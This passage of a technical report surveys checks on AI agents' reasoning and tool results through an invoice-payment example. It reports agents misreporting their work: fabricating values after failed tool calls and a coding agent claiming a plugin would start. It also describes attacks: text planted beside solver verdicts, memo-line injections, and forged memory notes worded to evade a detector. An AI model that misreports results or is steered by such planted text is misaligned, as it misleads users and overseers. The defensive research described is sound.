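| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

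Passing the check was strong evidence that a puzzle answer was correct, but it added little for biomedical questions. Answers that failed were not much more likely to be wrong. In tax law, about five out of six correct answers failed the check, so an agent that acted only on reasoning that passed would stop most of the time.

When the researchers gave the model VeriCoT's findings and asked it to revise its reasoning, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Accuracy changed little, falling by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rising by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two tasks. The revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify. In one tax case, the model had noted that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT's logic couldn't express. The model deleted the sentence, and the reasoning passed. An invoice agent could likewise delete a warning that a newer contract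 might exist.

Each step needs at least one model call for translation, and often more to add names, find premises and judge them. Token use and throughput are hard to compare across systems because, according to *VeriTrans* (2026), papers on translating language into logic seldom report them.

### How a false tool output becomes an accepted premise

When the invoice agent writes that the limit is $1,000, nothing accepted so far implies it, so VeriCoT looks for a premise. The model finds the figure in the superseded contract and proposes limit = 1,000. The judge checks this premise against the contract and approves it because the contract sets that limit. The rest of the reasoning then passes. An altered database row, such as one showing $440 instead of $560, has the same effect.

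Between 87% and 96% of the premises that VeriCoT drew from documents passed the judge, which checked whether they were faithful to the documents but not whether the documents were true. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the premises are correct.

The order in which the agent reads the contracts can also matter. If VeriCoT has accepted the $1,000 limit and the agent then finds the current contract, the $800 limit contradicts the accepted one. VeriCoT would flag the correct step as the error, unless the translation gave the two limits different names. A person reading the report could resolve this, but software that only prompted the model to remove the contradiction might cause it to drop the correct limit.

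Common-sense premises can introduce errors even when no document is false. If the agent assumes that the old contract still applies, the model might supply the premise that contracts remain in force unless they state an end date. That premise sounds reasonable and makes the step valid, but it is wrong for this supplier. The judge rejected 7% to 16% of common-sense premises in the three tests. For payments, the company could allow only premises from approved records and make the agent stop when it needs anything else.

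### Safe and proofs of mathematical steps

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, check solutions to mathematics problems with Lean 4, a language in which a small program verifies every step of a proof. A model splits a solution into steps and writes a theorem for each step whose proof would show that the step is correct. A second model then tries to prove the theorem, and Lean checks the proof. Each step has one of four outcomes:

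- the step needs no check, for example because it only repeats the question;
- the translation fails;
- the translation succeeds and the prover finds a proof;
- the translation succeeds but the prover finds no proof.

A step without a proof may still be correct, since the translation may be faulty or the prover too weak, so Safe doesn't reject it outright. Instead, a small neural network turns the sequence of outcomes into a score for the whole solution. Safe combines this score with one from a reward model, a model trained to rate reasoning, and picks the best of five solutions.

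One of the paper's examples shows that a proof doesn't check whether the problem was translated correctly. A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution gives an original price of $36. The theorem assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, and Lean confirms the $36. If the translating model had mistakenly written 0.6, Lean would have confirmed $24.

The researchers examined 43,652 steps from one model's solutions. GPT-4o translated 30,809 of them (71%) into valid Lean, and the prover proved 81% of those, or 57% of all steps. Another model judged that 18.6% of the translated statements matched the original text poorly. A solution can contain many valid steps and still go wrong at another, and whether a step was proved was only loosely related to whether the final answer was correct. Solutions with a correct answer supplied 56.7% of the proved steps and 40.4%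 of the steps where the proof failed.

Safe improved accuracy modestly. On a set of 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 49.1% with a single attempt, 58.1% when the best reward model chose among five solutions, and 60.0% with Safe. For GPT-4o, the figures were 76.9%, 79.8% and 80.4%. Each step averaged about one translation attempt and seven proof attempts. The researchers estimate that Safe makes four to eight times as many model queries as a reward model.

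### Checking what an agent says about code

A programming agent reads source files through its tools and then explains, for example, why a program crashes. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, split the correctness of such an explanation into two parts:

code ⇒ agent's claims

agent's claims ⇒ conclusion

The first part means that the agent's claims about the code are true, and the second means that those claims support its conclusion. The researchers checked only the second and left the first to future work. The invoice agent has the same gap if it checks its arithmetic but not its data.

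In their first test, an agent running Gemini 2.0 Flash explained 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. A complete explanation traces the variable's path from where it has no value to where the program uses it. A model turned each explanation into a list of facts, and a logic program checked whether they formed an unbroken chain. The agent explained each bug five times, and 88 of the 100 explanations were correct. The checker confirmed 18 of the correct explanations when the model extracted the facts once, and 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs, when it pooled the facts from up to five extractions. The checker confirmed none of the 12 wrong explanations.

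In the second test, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the two programs in each of 20 pairs did the same thing. It was right about 12 pairs, and the checker's verdict was right about 15. The checker caught six of the agent's eight mistakes but wrongly rejected three correct answers. In one case, the agent assumed from the names `has_value` and `IsEmpty` that the two functions were opposites. The checker treated them as unrelated and correctly found that the programs differed.

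The result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose 15 of the 20 pairs that their logic could represent fully. The checker was right about all 15 and wrong about the other five. The translation again took up to five model calls per pair.

### How often translations are wrong

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) measured how well three small models translate English sentences into first-order logic. On standard sets of simple sentences, 66% to 74% of the translations were correct. On a harder set of longer sentences, only 23% were correct, and 43% weren't well-formed formulas. Large current models probably do better, but the study didn't test them.

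Some sentences have no single correct translation into logic. "A manager must approve every invoice" could mean that the same manager must approve them all, or that different managers may approve different invoices. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a study of translating requirements into temporal logic, reports removing 48% of the data in existing test sets because it was ambiguous or inconsistent.

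A wrong translation can also give the right verdict by luck. Suppose the contract limits the total of a payment, but the translation limits each invoice separately. Under the superseded contract, which has a $1,000 limit, the correct and faulty translations both approve invoices of $340 and $560, which total $900. Testing only against that contract would therefore not reveal the error. Under the current contract, which has an $800 limit, the correct translation rejects the total, while the faulty one still approves both invoices.

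In the main test set of *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), 260 of 950 translations by models ran without an error and gave the expected verdict but didn't mean the same as the reference translation. The solver's verdict can't reveal such an error, since it is the same for both versions.

A common way to check a translation into a formula is to have a model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. Singh and colleagues found that this did little better than chance. It scored 0.578 on AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen faulty one, where guessing scores 0.5. A model they trained on examples of correct and faulty translations scored 0.950 on the same data. That model can flag suspicious formulas for a person to review, but it also makes mistakes, so its approval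 doesn't prove that a translation is correct.

FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz's own system, checks translations without relying on a language model's judgement. It uses a hand-written grammar of English to turn each possible reading of a sentence into a formula. Z3 then tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to one of them. When FOL-Proof had to certify every sentence in a problem before a logic program answered it, all the answers were correct. But a single uncertified sentence blocked the whole problem, so the system answered only 25.5% to 70.2% of questions, depending on the test set. The test sets use simple, artificial sentences, and a supplier contract would be much harder for the grammar.

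A grammatical formula may still not have the intended meaning. FOL-Proof accepted formulas that meant "no A is P" when the original sentence was "some A is not P". That error would turn "some invoice is not approved" into "no invoice is approved".

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service of this kind to companies that use its AI platform, Bedrock. Amazon's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how it works. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into a policy, which is a set of variables and formal rules. When a model answers a user, several language models independently translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. A solver then compares the result with the rules.

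The invoice agent's policy could contain a single rule, that a payment is allowed exactly when the total is no more than the limit. The main possible results would then look like this:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows | The total is $900 and the limit is $1,000, so the payment is allowed |
| Invalid | The claim breaks a rule | The total is $900 and the limit is $800, so the payment is allowed |
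| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | The total is $900, so the payment is allowed |
| Impossible | The premises conflict | The limit is $800 and the limit is $1,000 |
| Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagree | "The invoices are within the limit" could refer to each invoice or to their total |

The company sets the share of models that must agree on a translation. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong translations through but leaves more text unchecked. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because models can make the same mistake. For example, TriShieldRAG's three models agreed most on an answer that came from five forged documents.

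*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports soundness above 99%, with almost no claims wrongly certified as valid. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial agents, Amazon's service puts this approach into practice. The soundness result is much better than those of the research systems above, but it concerns whether text agrees with a policy, not whether the policy or the facts in the text are correct.

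The service checks only what its variables can express. In an AWS example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. It would probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, which AWS advises customers to treat as a warning. An invoice policy with no variable for whether a contract is in force would have the same weakness. Before a payment, the agent's software should treat any untranslated text as a failed check.

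The policy can go out of date. If the company writes the $1,000 limit into a rule, the service will enforce it until someone changes the policy. Customers can tie the service to a fixed, numbered version of the policy, which protects against accidental edits, but someone then has to switch versions when a new contract takes effect. It is safer to leave the figure out of the policy and have the agent's software fill it in from a verified record.

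### The narration gap

After the solver reaches its verdict, a model usually explains it to the user. Huang and Deng call the possible mismatch between verdict and explanation the narration gap. They gave five open models simple logic formulas and the solver's verdicts, which the researchers had checked independently, and asked the models to report the conclusions. Without an attack, the models contradicted the verdict in only 4 of 240 cases. The researchers then planted text in the formula or in a note beside it. A note could claim, for example, that the verdict came from an outdated version of the formula.

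| Condition | Answers that contradicted the verdict |
|---|---|
| Planted text, ordinary prompt | 61% |
| Planted text, prompt warns against untrusted text | 14% |
| Planted text written to defeat the warning | 22% or 43%, depending on the text |
| Software reports the verdict directly | 0%, by design |

With the ordinary prompt, the rate ranged from 28% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. In more than half of the successful attacks, the model correctly repeated the solver's verdict and then concluded the opposite. Software that only compared the repeated verdict with the real one would miss these cases.

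The study didn't include frontier models, which may resist such text better. However, the most effective planted text, which succeeded 71% of the time, contained no command. It worked more like data injection, so a model's resistance to planted instructions may not protect against it.

In the invoice task, suppose the solver has correctly found that $900 exceeds the $800 limit, but the supplier has written in the memo line that the check used an old limit and the payment is within the new one. The model reads both and tells the user that the payment can go ahead. If the agent only needs a yes or no, a simple fix is to have the payment software read the solver's verdict directly and block the payment, and to show the user a fixed message for that verdict. The model can still add an explanation, but it shouldn't be able to change the decision.

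The solver's answer is easy to misread because the solver searches for a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the claim holds and "satisfiable" means that it can fail. If a programmer mixes these up, the system will approve exactly the payments that the solver rejected. Relying on the solver's verdict is also enough only when the verdict determines the whole answer. A longer reply, such as a summary of several invoices with advice on next steps, contains statements that the solver never checked.

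### What better provers leave to people

Most of these tests used old models. The strongest models of 2026 write long proofs that Lean accepts, so they should be able to prove many of the steps that Safe's prover could not. Developers can let a model search freely for proofs because the checker rejects any that are wrong. But a better prover doesn't help when the theorem mistranslates the reasoning step. It may even make the error harder to spot, because if the faulty theorem is provable, a stronger prover is more likely to prove it, and there is then no failed proof to draw attention to the mistake.

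*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a process in which agents formalise what a program should do, translate the program and its requirements into a formal language, and search for a proof. The paper does not call this end-to-end verification because nothing formally guarantees the translations or the description of the program's environment. It proposes that users review the formal requirements using generated test cases and correct them where they don't match the intended behaviour.

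For the invoice agent, it is easy to prove that $900 is no more than $1,000, but harder to decide what the contract's limit means. The limit might apply to each payment or to each month, and it might or might not include tax. Someone who knows the contract has to settle these questions before anyone writes a formula.

Afterwards, the company has to keep the rules working. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* tells customers to write test questions like those their users will ask and refine the policy based on the results. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, a test may fail because of either the translation or the rules, and customers have to work out which. AWS considers the description of each variable the most important factor in translation accuracy. For example, the description of a variable called "total"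 should specify whether it includes tax and which currency it uses.

*SymDiag* (2026) presents a system that translates each reasoning step twice, independently, and flags steps where the translations differ. A large difference suggests a translation error rather than faulty reasoning.

The company can avoid translation if the data already has a fixed structure. The invoice amounts come from a database, and the limit could too. Ordinary code can then add the amounts and compare the total with the limit, without a language model. AWS gives similar advice for checking passwords against a set of requirements. A solver becomes worthwhile when many rules interact, for example when discounts, exemptions, approval levels and contract dates together determine whether a payment is allowed.

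### Tasks that resist formalisation

Checks work best for tasks with clear rules and few concepts, such as spending limits, eligibility for benefits or specific properties of a program. VeriCoT's results reflect this, with three times as much reasoning passing in logic puzzles as in tax law. The source of the difficulty varies from task to task:

- **Missing vocabulary.** For traffic law, *NeuroSTAR* found that the main obstacle was the lack of suitable basic terms to build formulas from. A contract that requires payment after "satisfactory delivery" poses the same problem, because someone first has to define what counts as satisfactory.
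- **Uncertainty.** An agent that investigates possible fraud reasons about what is likely, while the logic in VeriCoT handles only definite statements.
- **Limits of the formal language.** Liu and colleagues report that geometry and combinatorics can be hard to express in Lean. Amazon's service doesn't support free text as a variable and may reject complex arithmetic.
- **Open-ended goals.** Nobody can write a complete formal rule for a good summary, a polite reply to a supplier or a thorough search for relevant documents.

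## Does the agent's answer match the results that were verified?

An agent's answer does not always match the verified results. Signatures and proofs protect a result only until the model reads it, and the model can then report a different figure. It can also misreport a solver's verdict, claim a payment that never went through, or rely on a stored note about a check that never ran. In tests where tools failed, agents gave false answers in about 6% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Software takes milliseconds to compare amounts, counts and completed actions with a record of the tool calls, but paraphrases and conclusions are harder to check. An answer that accurately repeats false data passes these comparisons.

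### Answers after a failed tool call

Suppose the invoice agent looks up an amount and receives a reply with the status "ok" and an unreadable value. The agent should report that the lookup failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,024 questions about fictional company systems such as bank accounts, stock and personnel records. The model had to call a tool, every call returned the same unusable result, and the answer wasn't available anywhere else.

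A second model classified a reply as dishonest if it presented a value that the result didn't support or gave a made-up reason for not answering, such as a privacy policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model in the study, gave dishonest replies 10.2% of the time with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's value. In a slightly different test, the rate was 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents.

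The tool's status message affected the model's honesty more than the prompt did. When the status was "error", the model gave no dishonest replies under the prompt with the 14.1% rate. When the status was "ok" but the tool had blacked out the value, the model replied dishonestly 45.3% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a reply that repeated the blacked-out or garbled text as the answer also counted as a fabrication. A person would notice that such an answer was wrong, though a payment program might not.

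The best remedy was to instruct the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. This cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. With CrewAI's prompt, it cut them from 28.3% to 6.1% on half of the subject areas. Software can read this line and stop a payment if the status is FAILED or missing. But if someone changes $560 to $440 in the database, the tool still returns a usable value, so the model will correctly write OK and this check won't stop the payment.

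### Partial results

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gave agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made tool calls fail in nine ways. It compared the final answers of 2,100 such runs with the correct ones.

| Model | False answer | Correct answer | Honest report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
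| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

The kind of failure affected the rate of false answers more than the choice of model did. Agents gave false answers in 15.3% of runs where the system denied them access to a file, and in 38.3% where a tool returned plausible but incomplete data. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, although the agent correctly added up the rows it received and invented nothing. It failed to notice that rows were missing, as the invoice agent would if it received only the $560 invoice.

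The researchers also tested a monitor that uses ordinary code to check whether the values in an answer appear in any tool output, and recalculates sums and averages from the rows. Combining the monitor with a stronger model that supervised the agent reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. On incomplete data the combination helped much less, lowering false answers from 38.3% to 32.1%, and neither the code checks alone nor an instruction never to make up values helped. Recalculating a sum can't reveal missing rows, because the sum is correct for the rows the agent received. A proof that the database left nothing out would address this problem directly.

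### Receipts for tool calls

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presents NabaOS, a system that compares an agent's answer with a record of its tool calls. The software that runs the agent carries out each call and creates a receipt with:

- an identifier, the tool's name, the time and the duration;
- a hash of the input and a hash of the output;
- the number of results and the key facts, such as names and amounts;
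- an HMAC tag made with a key that the model never sees.

The model can't create a valid receipt for a call that never happened. Basu says that changing the number of results would also invalidate the tag, but the published formula covers only the identifier, tool name, hashes and time, so the software has to protect the count and the key facts in some other way or extract them again from the original output.

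NabaOS prompts the model to label each claim in its answer with the kind of evidence behind it and the receipt it relies on. NabaOS then checks each kind differently.

| Kind of claim | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct report | The count and facts match the receipt | "Two invoices are in the range" |
| Absence | The tool returned no results | "There are no overdue invoices" |
| Outside source | The agent fetched that source | "The supplier's website gives a new address" |
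| Inference | The facts behind it appear in a receipt | "The supplier has raised its prices" |
| Comparison | The comparison is valid | "This is like last year's order" |
| No evidence | None, so NabaOS flags the claim | "This supplier is usually reliable" |

For inferences, NabaOS confirms that the underlying facts exist, but not that the conclusion follows from them. It also relies on the model to label its claims honestly. Between 85% and 92% of replies included the labels, depending on the model, and NabaOS treats replies without them as having no evidence.

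Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. The answer was correct in 600 of them, and in the other 1,200 Basu had added an error to a correct answer.

| Added error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
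| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but its rates for the six types of error average 87%, even though each type had the same number of scenarios. NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Fetching a cited web page again to check it takes another 200 to 500 milliseconds.

Answers with the highest rating, "Fully Verified", were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the incorrect ones repeated an error in the tool's output. This accuracy depends on how often the tools are wrong, so it is little evidence of safety under attack. If the database returns $440 instead of $560, the receipt records $440, and the agent gets the highest rating for repeating the wrong amount. Basu warns that someone who controls a tool could use the rating to make false information look trustworthy.

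### Numbers and completed actions

Copied numbers are the easiest claims to check. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a design from the World Bank, the model tags each number it writes with the identifier of its source value. The program that displays the answer looks up that value and marks the number "verified" if the two match. A rule sets how close they must be. If the source gives economic growth of 5.7%, an answer of 6% passes only if the rule allows rounding to whole numbers. For payments, the company should require an exact match.

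The display program places the marks, so neither the model nor an attacker can fake one by writing "verified" in the text. A number without an identifier gets no mark. However, the mark covers only the number, so in "The $560 invoice is a duplicate", $560 could be marked even if the invoice isn't a duplicate. Solatorio says that PCN doesn't show that the source data is true, so a falsified $440 would also be marked as verified.

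The $900 total doesn't appear in any tool output, so software has to add $340 and $560 itself and compare the result with the agent's figure. This works because everyone agrees on how to calculate a sum.

Checking claims about actions takes some interpretation, since "I've paid the supplier" and "the invoice is settled" can describe the same payment. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses a small language model to find statements that an action is complete, then looks for a signed receipt of a successful call with the same target. In 60 live test runs, the system caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 legitimate ones. These false alarms make it better suited to having an agent check its wording than to blocking answers. The system also accepts a tool's report of success, so it would not detect a payment service that falsely reports a completed transfer.

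### Claims that go further than the evidence

Agents sometimes base false claims on tool calls that really happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program it normally connects to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. A receipt would have confirmed that the test ran and succeeded, but the agent claimed more than the test had shown.

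The wording of a tool's output can encourage such claims. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 had 4,772 matches, but the tool returned at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". Agents sometimes reported that the archive held only 20 documents from that year. In tests with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of answers about totals like this went beyond the evidence. When the output gave the full number of matches and explained that most weren't listed, none of the answers did.

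Using a second model to check the answer didn't solve the problem. Three models judged 30 false answers against tool output that left out search limits, total counts or uncertainty, and they accepted the answers in all 90 judgments. When the researcher supplied the clearer output instead, the models rejected the answers all 90 times. A receipt with a result count of 20 would have the same weakness as the original output, so tools should report how many records matched as well as how many they returned.

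Despite the clearer wording, agents still confused document numbers with the numbers of scanned pages in 94% of answers, even when the output labelled them. An invoice agent could similarly mistake a supplier number for an invoice number, so its software should check the type of each number before using it.

### Tying a claim to its evidence

An agent's answer may cite a genuine contract and come with a genuine log of its tool calls, but the citation may have been made for a different answer. Suppose the agent correctly reports on Monday that a $340 payment is within the contract's limit. On Wednesday, someone attaches Monday's evidence to a statement that a $900 payment is within the limit. The contract and both logs are real, but Monday's evidence doesn't support the statement about the $900 payment.

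Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by combining everything in one hash. In simplified form:

joint hash = H(steps ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ versions)

"Steps" is a hash of everything the agent did, in order, up to its answer. "Position" is the exact place in the answer, or in an earlier action, where the claim appears. "Evidence" identifies the supporting passage by its document, location, wording and hash. "Versions" records which version of the source the agent saw and whether it had permission to read it. The joint hash changes if any of these is replaced.

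The researchers made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a claim to another run or replacing a document with a different version. Checking the receipts detected 1,275 of them. For substitutions that moved a claim, checking the full receipt detected 99.2%, compared with 22.7% when the citation and log shared only a run number.

An auditor can check a receipt later in two ways. Bundle replay reloads the saved record and recalculates the hashes in 1.3 milliseconds, which detects changes to the saved answer, evidence, order of steps or source version. The second method runs the agent again and compares the new steps with the old ones, which took 16.9 seconds on average. This shows whether the agent or its tools now behave differently, though a difference may have an innocent cause such as a timeout.

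A valid receipt doesn't mean that the passage supports the claim. On 384 claim-passage pairs labelled by people, accepting every claim with a valid receipt would have let through 94% of the unsupported claims. A rule that looked for shared words let through 32%. Adding checks for contradictory words and for mismatched numbers, names and dates reduced this to 7%, but the stricter rule also rejected 15% of the supported claims.

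The receipt does not show that the source is true, either. If the agent quotes a forged contract with a $1,000 limit, every hash still matches. An outdated contract is easier to catch because the receipt records its version. In the tests, checking versions exposed 189 of 190 outdated documents, but the check needs a reliable list of current versions. Hu and colleagues also assume that the software recording the tool outputs can be trusted.

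### Forged memories of a check

Many agents save notes about their work and read them later. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants false records of completed safety checks in these notes. For the invoice agent, the planted note could be "The bank details for this supplier have already been confirmed." The agent then skips the check and pays into the attacker's account. The note contains no command. To plant it, the attacker only needs a way to write to the agent's memory, for example through a hijacked plugin.

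Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, propose a defence called PoEM that ignores the wording of the notes. The trusted software that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate ledger and adds an entry whenever a safety check really runs. Each entry has a tag:

mᵢ = HMAC(k, aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

where k is a secret key, aᵢ the action, xᵢ its subject (such as a supplier), sᵢ the step number and mᵢ₋₁ the previous entry's tag. Because each tag depends on the one before, changing an old entry breaks the chain. When the agent wants to skip a check, PoEM verifies the chain and looks for an entry with the same action and subject. If there isn't one, the software runs the check.

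Rahman and Kim compared PoEM with other defences on three simulated tasks: adding medical records, answering questions and making purchases. They worded the forged notes to avoid the phrases flagged by SENTINEL, the defence published with the original attack. The results below are for GPT-4o. The last column shows how often the agent could still skip a check that had actually been done.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Legitimate skips allowed |
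|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL, which looks for suspicious wording | 99% | 67% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 85% | 100% |
| Signed notes | 99% | 100% |
| Always run the check | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 100% |

Signing the notes didn't stop the attack because the hijacked plugin had permission to write to memory, so its forged notes carried valid signatures. Without a defence, the reworded notes succeeded against the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 44% of the time. Rahman and Kim attribute GPT-4o's higher rate to its better understanding of what the notes implied. They didn't test any current model, but PoEM's decision doesn't depend on how well the model resists the notes.

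With 1,000 entries in the ledger, PoEM's check took 1.46 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time one model call takes. With 100,000 entries it took 150 milliseconds, because PoEM verifies the whole chain each time. Remembering the last verified entry would avoid most of that work. The measurements used a ledger held in memory, so they exclude the time to save entries to disk.

Always running the check was just as secure, and for many payments it is simpler. Comparing $900 with the contract limit takes almost no time, so the invoice agent has no reason to skip the check. PoEM is more useful when a check is slow or needs a person, such as a manager who must approve a new supplier. It protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, and anyone who steals the secret key can forge entries.

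A ledger entry proves that a check ran, but not that the check used correct data. If the software compared the invoices with the limit after someone had changed $560 to $440, the entry is genuine, and PoEM will let the agent skip the check next time. The published entry format also has no field for the check's result or an expiry date, so an entry from last month would still count after the contract limit fell from $1,000 to $800. Rahman and Kim recommend an expiry date or a repeat check where data can change. For payments, the company could also record the result and a hash of the invoices and contract, so that a change to any of them triggers a new check.

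## What limits the harm when an authentic result is false?

A company can limit the harm from a false result by restricting what the result may influence. For example, it can allow payments only to accounts in its supplier register, even if an invoice or email lists a different account. Such a rule doesn't correct the data, so the company can still pay a false amount taken from its own database. Strict rules also stop agents from finishing some ordinary tasks. In published tests of CaMeL, a design of this kind, agents completed 41% to 58% fewer tasks than without it.

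### How CaMeL keeps data away from the plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is a program that carries out a plan line by line. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. **Plan.** The first model, the planner, sees the user's request but no tool output. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
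2. **Read.** When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an amount.
3. **Label.** The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
4. **Check.** Before each tool call, a policy written in advance examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

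For the invoice task, the plan might look like this:

```
invoices = query_invoices(supplier, 300, 600)
total    = sum(invoices.amount)
contract = search_contracts(supplier)
limit    = quarantined_model("payment limit", contract)
account  = look_up_register(supplier)
if total <= limit:
    pay(account, total)
```

The planner never reads the invoices, so a command in a memo line can't add a step to the plan and can only affect the values it already uses. Those values keep their labels through every calculation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the basic rule that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps the "untrusted" label.

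### A rule for bank accounts

The company could add this policy for payments:

allow pay(account, amount) only if sources(account) = {supplier register}

Suppose an outsider emails the company to say that the supplier has changed banks. If the plan took the account number from that email, the label would show this and the policy would block the payment.

Such rules work only if the labels are detailed enough. A database row may contain an amount that the company's staff entered and a memo that the supplier wrote. With one label for the whole row, the company would have to trust both or neither. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a similar system, FIDES, which allows a separate label for each field.

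The account rule doesn't catch a false amount. If someone changes $560 to $440 in the database, the total of $780 still comes from the expected source, and the agent pays. The money goes to the supplier's real account, so an outsider gains nothing, but a supplier trying to get around the contract limit succeeds.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter rule:

AG(pay ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

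AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one that depends on untrusted data. This rule blocks every payment in the task if the company labels its invoice database untrusted, but allows the $780 payment if the database is labelled trusted.

Neither rule stops a forged contract, because the contract's limit only determines whether the payment call happens and isn't an argument of the call. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks this indirect influence, so it stopped every data injection in the tests by Choi and colleagues, but it also kept the agent from completing most ordinary tasks.

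CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks rules about the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of all its possible paths, and a model checker searches them for a violation, such as a payment without an earlier approval step. If the checker finds a violation, the planner gets that path and tries to repair the plan. Rules that depend on actual values still can't be checked until the plan runs.

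### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks and tokens

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, and Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, both tested CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo or an extended version of it. These are the results without any attack:

| Models | No defence | CaMeL | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 79.6% | 46.8% | Lin and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.3% | 30.8% | Lin and colleagues |
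| 15 open models, mostly small (average) | 59.4% | 24.9% | Xu and colleagues |

None of the 949 attacks that came through data in Lin and colleagues' study succeeded, and only 20 of the 13,935 in Xu and colleagues' study did.

CaMeL used about three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Xu and colleagues measured 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task. The increase in output can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports 456,000 output tokens with CaMeL and 13,000 without it, although the CaMeL runs allowed five attempts per task.

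Some of the drop in completed tasks comes from programs that don't run. The small model Granite 4.2 8B failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs, despite up to ten rounds of repairs. Among the Gemma 4 models, the failure rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest to 3.3% for the largest, so current frontier models probably lose few tasks this way. They would still have to plan without seeing the data, which is difficult when the next step depends on what a document says.

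In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, the model lists its intended actions instead of writing a program, and it does so before reading any data. Ordinary code then blocks any action whose recipient, account or amount doesn't appear in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed about as many tasks under attack as CaMeL (29.0% against 27.2%) while using 18% as many tokens.

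The rule suits requests such as "send $340 to this account". In the invoice task, the user never mentions an account number or the $900 total, so CapLite would ask for confirmation of both. Confirmation helps only if the user checks them against something other than the figures the agent supplied.

### ContractGuard and false claims about tools

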